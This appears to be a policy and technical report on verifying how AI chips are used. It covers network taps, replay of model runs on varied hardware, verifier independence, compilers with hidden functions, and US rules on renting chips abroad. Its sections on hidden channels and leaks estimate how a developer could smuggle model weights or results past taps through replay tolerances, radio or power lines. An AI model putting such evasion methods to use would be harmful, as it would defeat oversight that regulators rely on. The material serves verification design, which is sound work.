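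The gateway also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals less. Optical splitters, made by fusing glass fibres together, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

The verifier's tap could still hide signals in the light itself, for example by slightly varying its wavelength. To prevent this, the prover's equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as fresh light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged.

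Financial markets already use much of this technology. The German stock exchange has 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, and similar products handle up to 400 gigabits per second. The gateway exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Researchers at Rice University scrubbed headers at that speed, but they used a commercial programmable switch. A treaty would probably need a purpose-built FPGA, which nobody has made yet.

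Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested the hashing step at close to 400 gigabits per second. An ordinary server with a 32-core AMD processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but no method kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. The server was faster than Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card, which reached only about 162 gigabits per second using its encryption hardware.

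The two fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key, which doesn't fit Cankaya's design. The prover has to calculate the same hashes as the tap, so it would need the key, and anyone with an AES-GMAC key can construct a false record with the same hash as the real one. BLAKE3, which is secure without a key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

An FPGA may solve this problem. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that hashing 400 gigabits per second with SHA-3, which also needs no key, would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. Amodo plans to explore an FPGA version.

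### The parts list

| Part | Available now | Prototype | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay processors | AMD accelerators; AMD, Intel and Arm server processors | One full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, emulated without a GPU | Exact replay of a frontier model or a training step |
| Compiler and libraries | AMD's mostly open ROCm; open compilers for ordinary processors | RepOps; a reconstruction of cuBLAS for Nvidia chips | The same reconstruction for other makers' chips |
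| Arithmetic models | Software models of Nvidia and AMD matrix circuits | Emulators that add the behaviour of Nvidia's libraries | Models of Google, Amazon and Huawei chips |
| Small trusted devices | FPGAs, including some for classified networks | TrustGuard's gatekeeper | An instructor for AI replay |
| Network taps | Taps for stock exchanges | Header scrubbing at 100 gigabits per second; hashing at 400 | One FPGA device that does both |
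| Optical parts | Splitters and one-way links | Early designs for sampling traffic inside data centres | Proof that splitters leave enough light on the fastest links |
| Guards and shielding | Secure rooms, cameras and seals | Few designs at data-centre scale | Cheap power-line filters and enclosures; agreed inspection rules |

A verifier could get nearly all of these parts without Nvidia's cooperation. It would still need a few Nvidia chips to measure, because a model of a chip's arithmetic is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and each new generation of chips needs new tests. Identical chips give identical results, so the verifier could buy the chips second-hand from a seller who doesn't know what they are for.

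### How large would the replay cluster be?

For inference, the number of processors each party needs is:

2 × active parameters × tokens per request × requests per day × slowdown ÷ (86,400 × FLOP/s per processor)

The slowdown is how much longer emulation takes than ordinary arithmetic, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Cankaya assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and an AMD server processor with a peak of 27 trillion FLOP/s. At 60% utilisation, the processor would run at about 16 trillion FLOP/s.

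| Case | Requests per day | Tokens per request | Slowdown | Processors per party | For three parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's main estimate | 3,200 | 6,000 | 10 | 27 | 82 |
| Same sample, slower emulator | 3,200 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 8,200 |
| More and longer requests | 32,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 4,600 | 13,700 |

Checking 3,200 requests a day gives a 96% daily chance of catching a developer who falsifies 0.1% of its records. For the last case, Cankaya gives about 275 processors per party before the slowdown, assuming they run at peak speed. At 60% of peak speed, each party would need about 460, or 4,600 with the slowdown.

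If a processor and its share of a server together cost $20,000, the three clusters would cost about $1.6 million in the first case and $270 million in the last. That is between 0.02% and 3% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost that Cankaya cites for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

A verifier looking only for very large violations could use much less hardware. On the 100,000-chip cluster discussed earlier, it would take about 100 clean checks to rule out a training run at the EU threshold disguised as customer requests. One processor could emulate those checks in 21 hours if each covered 6,000 tokens.

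Training is far more demanding to check. Each party would need about 1,200 of these processors for a year to emulate 1% of the Apertus run. The sixteen AMD accelerator servers described earlier could do an approximate replay in about twelve days. The verifier therefore needs executors for training, and must accept results that match only within a tolerance unless the developer trained with arithmetic that other chips can reproduce.

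### How independent are the machines?

Three machines are much safer than one only if they don't share the same flaws. Suppose each has a chance *p* of giving a wrong verdict, and a share *c* of those failures has a cause common to all three. The chance that all three fail together is roughly:

*c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)^3

If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing (*p*) and the machines share no flaws, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 5% of failures have a common cause (*c* = 0.05), the chance rises to one in 20,000. Nobody knows the value of *c* for a system like this, but a small increase in it can outweigh the benefit of adding another machine.

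Rival chips often share suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, and their memory comes mostly from the same three companies. Most chip designers also use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. An attacker inside one of these suppliers might be able to tamper with machines from different brands.

The software overlaps too. Nvidia's and AMD's compilers both build on LLVM, an open-source project, and AMD adapted its communication library from Nvidia's. If all three parties used PyTorch and the same attention kernel, a mistake in either could give them the same wrong answer, and they might then all accuse an honest developer.

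Emulation makes it easier to avoid shared hardware because it can run on any processor. One party could use Intel processors from Intel's own factories, another could use Chinese-made processors, and a third could use machines that predate the agreement. All of them would be slow, but when checking inference, the sample can be small enough that the speed doesn't matter.

The parties would also need different emulators. Cankaya's emulator is based on models of Nvidia's circuits from the University of Leeds and Microsoft Research, so three copies of it would repeat any mistake in those models. Hawkeye is a third, separately developed model, but it covers only individual matrix multiplications.

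Security researchers use the same idea on a single machine. An N-variant system runs several versions of a program on the same input and withholds the output until they agree. An attacker can produce a false result only by finding one input that defeats every version.

Writing programs separately doesn't make their mistakes independent, however. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, probably because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

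Compilers need a check of their own. A compromised compiler can insert a hidden function into every program it translates, including new copies of itself, while its source code looks clean. David A. Wheeler's method for detecting this, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
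3. Compare this result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

A match shows that the suspect compiler does what its source code says, unless both compilers contain the same hidden function. The method requires the source code and a repeatable build process. An auditor could try it on AMD's open-source compiler, but not on the last stage of Nvidia's, which is closed-source. The method also can't reveal flaws in the source code or in a chip's firmware.

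### Traffic too heavy to record

Customer traffic is light because it is mostly text. Cankaya estimates that 256 Nvidia H100s produce about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging, that is 0.77 gigabits per second, or about 600 gigabits per second for a data centre with 200,000 chips. Even if actual traffic were a hundred times higher, about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers could record all of it, for around $885,000.

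The traffic between chips is much heavier than customer traffic. Each chip in a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. At full speed, a single rack would carry more than 800 times the estimated customer traffic of the entire data centre. No tap could keep all of that, so Cankaya proposes sampling it at random.

Even sampling may be impossible inside a rack, where the links are usually copper, because an electrical signal at these speeds can't simply be split like light in a fibre. A tap would need Nvidia to modify its switches, or the makers of signal boosters to add an outlet to their devices. Cankaya expects either change to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. With Google's TPUs, a tap between groups could miss an entire training run, because more than 9,000 chips can work as one group.

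Cankaya proposes tapping the edge of the data centre first and then the links to its storage. The storage traffic shows which data the chips read and which checkpoints they save, and recording its hashes would cost about 0.3–0.5% as much as the data centre. These taps would miss a hidden run that kept its data and checkpoints in the chips' own servers, which is one reason to combine them with memory wipes.

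### Hidden channels and leaks

A developer could also use traffic that the taps do record to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much could escape from 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. If replay tolerates small differences, each token can hide about 0.1 bits:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

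That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day. Exact replay would prevent most of the larger leak, so progress on reproducible arithmetic matters more here than a better tap.

The developer might also bypass the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep such channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the channel could carry 11 megabytes of text a day, or several thousand pages. Moving a secretly trained model elsewhere would therefore be very hard, but someone could still use one on site and send out its answers.

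A treaty partner doesn't want to be caught, which helps the verifier. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A state could practise its attack on a copy of the system, but it would have to get past every layer on every attempt. Whether that would deter the state depends on how much it could gain, and some governments might accept a high risk for a decisive military advantage.

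Leaks out of the sealed room are harder to tolerate because the verifier's machine there handles model weights and customer data, and even a few bits could matter. The machine could signal one bit by deliberately producing an error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors are acceptable. The room may need only three racks, which makes it much easier to guard than the whole data centre. But Cankaya still asks how to power the room and load its software without opening another channel for leaks.

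Arms-control engineers have faced the same conflict. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine. It analysed radiation readings and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. A similar device, TRIS, used custom hardware to compare a simplified radiation reading in isolation.

The sealed-room design borrows the minimal yes-or-no answer from CIVET and TRIS, but its machines have a much harder job. Those two systems each did one fixed task, while an AI auditor would need to load new programs as models and rules change. Each also relied on a single device that both sides accepted, whereas Cankaya's design uses several.

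### Cost and field trials

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Edge taps would cost about 0.01% and storage taps 0.3–0.5%. Sampling the optical links between chips would add another 0.2–1.5%, depending on how close the taps are to the chips. With a small replay cluster, the total would be roughly 0.5–2%. Guards, inspections, shielding and lost computing time would be extra. The 10% target looks reachable based on these estimates, but 1% probably requires leaving out some of the taps between chips.

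Nobody has tested these estimates on a working system, though two pilots are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, an approximate replay method, on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project with two servers and 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute runs the attacks without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid hopes to have tested several neglected parts of the field within 18 months.

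Lucid's first configuration depends partly on Nvidia, because it uses attestation to show which model is running. It is also meant to estimate computation from power readings to within 10%. On the 100,000-chip cluster, an error that large could hide a run three times the EU threshold. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty and that scaling to 100,000 accelerators is unsolved.

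The gateway's designers, including Cankaya, expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Fides*, an open-source project, has produced a software test version of a packet-hashing tap. *Fides* also reports that Amodo rated only four of the field's 17 engineering workstreams as active. According to Lucid Computing, the areas Amodo considers behind schedule include the security of the replay servers and ways to prove that taps are correctly installed. Nobody has yet started testing a replay system's security by attacking it.

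Both pilots monitor only Nvidia chips. A stronger test of independence would replay the same requests on AMD accelerators and on ordinary processors, with separately written software, and include some false records to see whether every machine detects them.

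## Does a more varied hardware market make regulation easier or harder?

An auditor can replay an Nvidia run on AMD accelerators only because AMD has enough other customers to keep making them. But auditors must work with another set of readings, signing keys and rounding rules for each additional maker whose chips developers use. People who want AI computing to be checkable therefore disagree about whether Nvidia's dominance helps.

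### One supplier to regulate

The argument for a concentrated market is mostly practical. If one company makes the chips, a government that wants them to log their work has only that company to persuade or compel. Inspectors can compare the chips they count with one maker's sales records, and researchers have only one family of matrix circuits to understand. Scher and Thiergart's plan to track chips from the factory relies on few companies being able to make them. Shavit's logging scheme needs the chip maker to sign the right firmware, which would be easier to arrange with one maker than with six.

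*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, makes a geopolitical version of the argument. The firm wants the US to get partner countries to build on American chips, and to require operators, intermediaries and users to provide verifiable data on who uses the chips and how. It suspects that Chinese AI depends on American chips more than either the US or Chinese government acknowledges, and that the US can't use this dependence as leverage without better information.

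Its main example is Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the Saudi university KAUST. The machine's GPU section is monitored under arrangements derived from the conditions of its US export licence, so a foreign operator accepted checks that no treaty required. Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it works on the project as the approved security consultant. It also concedes that its showcase projects had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licences. One such agreement doesn't show that hundreds of ordinary data centres would accept the same terms.

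### One company's word

Cankaya's replay system needs at least three machines with different supply chains, which a market with one supplier can't provide. Baker and colleagues' concern about untrusted suppliers is also more serious when every signature depends on the same supplier. A leaked Nvidia key or a false Nvidia statement could undermine most checks at once, and the US government has legal power over the company. European regulators may accept these risks, but China won't.

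A single supplier's sales records don't show where its chips end up, either. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

Much of the disagreement comes from not separating variety in the chips developers use from variety in the chips auditors own. If developers used chips from five makers, with three generations of each in service, auditors might need fifteen arithmetic models instead of the three they would need for one maker. But for independent replay, an auditor needs only one or two stacks besides the developer's. Auditing would be easiest if developers all trained on the same well-documented chips and auditors owned several other kinds.

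The market won't produce that arrangement, because nobody designs accelerators just for auditors. Anthropic, Google and others already train on several hardware stacks. Auditors will therefore have the extra work of checking them whether or not regulators encourage variety, so they might as well get the benefits of that variety too.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

US export controls show how much a government can do with a dominant national supplier. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a 2009 opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Providers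 could rent chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary without a licence, even though selling chips to the same subsidiary has required one since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

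Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the EU threshold. The US rule therefore covers clusters that are fairly small for frontier training.

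The rule gives operators and exporters several duties:

- They must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries.
- An operator that starts supplying such customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if it wasn't involved in the original export of the chips.
- An operator that was already supplying them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
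- Operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with a US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

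### How could BIS check compliance?

A threshold based on capacity is much easier to check than one based on FLOP. BIS needs to know only how many chips of each type a customer can use, not their utilisation or running time. The calculation also works for any maker's chips, and the number format makes little difference for most of them. A more varied market therefore adds little work beyond recording the peak speed of each new type of chip.

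The harder questions are about customers.

| What BIS needs to know | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the operator has | Sales records, inspections, Nvidia's fleet-management tool | Smuggled and resold chips may be missing |
| Who controls the customer | Company registers, payments, contracts | Shell companies and resellers |
| How much capacity the customer gets | Billing and job-scheduling records | The operator holds the records |
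| Whether several sites count as one | Network plans and traffic between sites | The operator describes its own network |
| Whether an exemption applies | Source code, replay of samples | Power readings don't reveal a model's purpose |

Technical monitoring alone would be too coarse to detect the use of 760 chips, which are less than 0.8% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Accounting for all but 3% of the centre's compute would rule out a hidden run at the EU threshold in 90 days, but that remainder is four times too large here. Nvidia's location tool doesn't show who is renting a chip, so BIS has to rely on customer records and on people willing to report false ones. BIS would also have to compare records from different operators to notice a customer who splits its rentals among unlinked sites.

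The last row of the table matters because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. To check that exemption, BIS has to know what the chips are computing. Some recommenders need clusters as large as Meta's, so a huge training job could be exempt or could be what the rule is meant to stop. The sensor experiments were designed to distinguish training from other work, but both cases involve training. An inspector would probably have to read the code or replay a sample.

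BIS already asks for more information about chips sold into China itself. Under a rule it issued in January 2026, exporters must list intended remote users in China and seven other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A similar list from every large data centre that rents out American chips would make it easier to add up a customer's contracts, but honest operators would have to disclose a lot of commercial information.

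The main penalty for operators is losing access to American chips. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats work because operators want Nvidia's next generation of chips, and they would matter less if Huawei's chips were just as good and easy to buy. This is a strong argument for a concentrated market, but only for the government that controls the dominant supplier.

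### The chip bills in Congress

The House's annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December.

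Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other makers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK, would be exempt from the new equipment controls.

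The AI Overwatch and Match Acts would affect the variety of hardware in opposite ways. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales would give Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei, while the Match Act's tighter equipment controls would make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet that demand. Neither measure would show an auditor what existing chips are doing.

### Do export controls speed up the move to Chinese chips?

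Alternative hardware stacks are probably viable, but more clearly for running models than for training the largest ones. Huawei's shipments in China are now close to Nvidia's, but DeepSeek's planned Huawei data centre is for running models. According to Alvarez & Marsal, Huawei has deployed about 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems and announced a cluster of 500,000 chips for late 2026.

This growth may have causes other than export controls. Beijing has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers, including doubts about the safety of Nvidia's H20. Nvidia also didn't win back most of the market after the US opened a route for some sales in January 2026. Buyers may have switched for good, but the licence terms also capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its US volume (Federal Register, 2026).

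Smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers didn't consider Huawei's chips an adequate substitute for Nvidia's. Alvarez & Marsal cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even at the low end, the controls had not forced everyone onto Chinese hardware. Developers could also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after its trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips.

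The new rule will be a better test because it restricts rentals. If Chinese developers respond by training their largest models on Ascend chips, that would be much stronger evidence than a change in overall shipments. The five countries that now face licence requirements are also worth watching. In April, seven months before the rule, Huawei Cloud extended its service for running AI models to nine countries, including Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

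A move to Ascend would make international verification harder in the short term, because outsiders know little about the chip's arithmetic and using it carries legal risks. But it would also give China a domestic supplier for a replay system in which each side brings machines it trusts.

### What could governments change?

Some of the options below come from existing proposals, while others follow from the technical findings on replay and monitoring.

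| Option | What it would fix | Cost or remaining problem | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published arithmetic specifications | Auditors could emulate a chip without first working out its rounding rules | Makers reveal design details; auditors still have to test the chips | Follows from the work on Nvidia's and AMD's matrix circuits |
| A common format for chip readings | One program could read data from every maker's chips | Makers must agree on definitions; operators can still falsify readings | Follows from the poor transfer of some classifiers between chips |
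| Open attestation services | Auditors could check reports without using the maker's servers | The maker still controls the original keys | Petrie and colleagues propose an open design for a separate monitoring chip; opening today's services is an extension of that idea |
| Public purchase of varied replay hardware | Auditors would have machines that neither the developer nor its supplier controls | About $1.6 million for the smallest three-party processor cluster, plus engineers | Cankaya proposes the varied machines; buying them for a domestic regulator is an extension |
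| Competition remedies | Auditors could translate CUDA code more cheaply and with less legal risk | Cases take years and don't reveal a chip's arithmetic | French officials are examining dependence on CUDA, but for competition reasons |

Published arithmetic specifications seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. Chip makers already know how their circuits add and round, and researchers have worked out many of Nvidia's rules from the outside, so keeping such rules secret protects little. Specifications would help most with Google, Amazon and Huawei chips, although auditors would also need to know the order in which each maker's libraries add numbers. A government could make publication a condition of buying a company's chips. In the US, the January rule already requires independent laboratories to confirm chips' technical capabilities before export to China, and BIS could ask them to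 test rounding as well.

A regulator that buys replay hardware should also pay for the software to use it, since adapting a developer's code can cost more than the replay. The EU's AI Office could start with a few machines and one developer's code, then buy more once it knows which checks work.

A common format for records of chip use would become more useful as the number of chip makers grows. BIS already does something somewhat similar with TPP, a single measure of performance that it applies to every maker's chips. A basic record could list a chip's identity, active time, energy use and network traffic. Regulators would still need outside meters to check some of those figures, because a common format doesn't ensure that the readings are accurate.

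Making attestation open would require more than the checking program that Nvidia already lets customers run. If hardware makers published their firmware's source code, outsiders could build the firmware themselves and confirm that its hash matched the official one, but attackers would also have more to study.

Another proposal, from Alvarez & Marsal, is to make outside overseers a regular part of large AI chip exports. They could check customer records that sensors can't interpret. The firm stands to gain from such a requirement, and it hasn't specified who would accredit the overseers, how to prevent conflicts of interest or who would be liable for mistakes.
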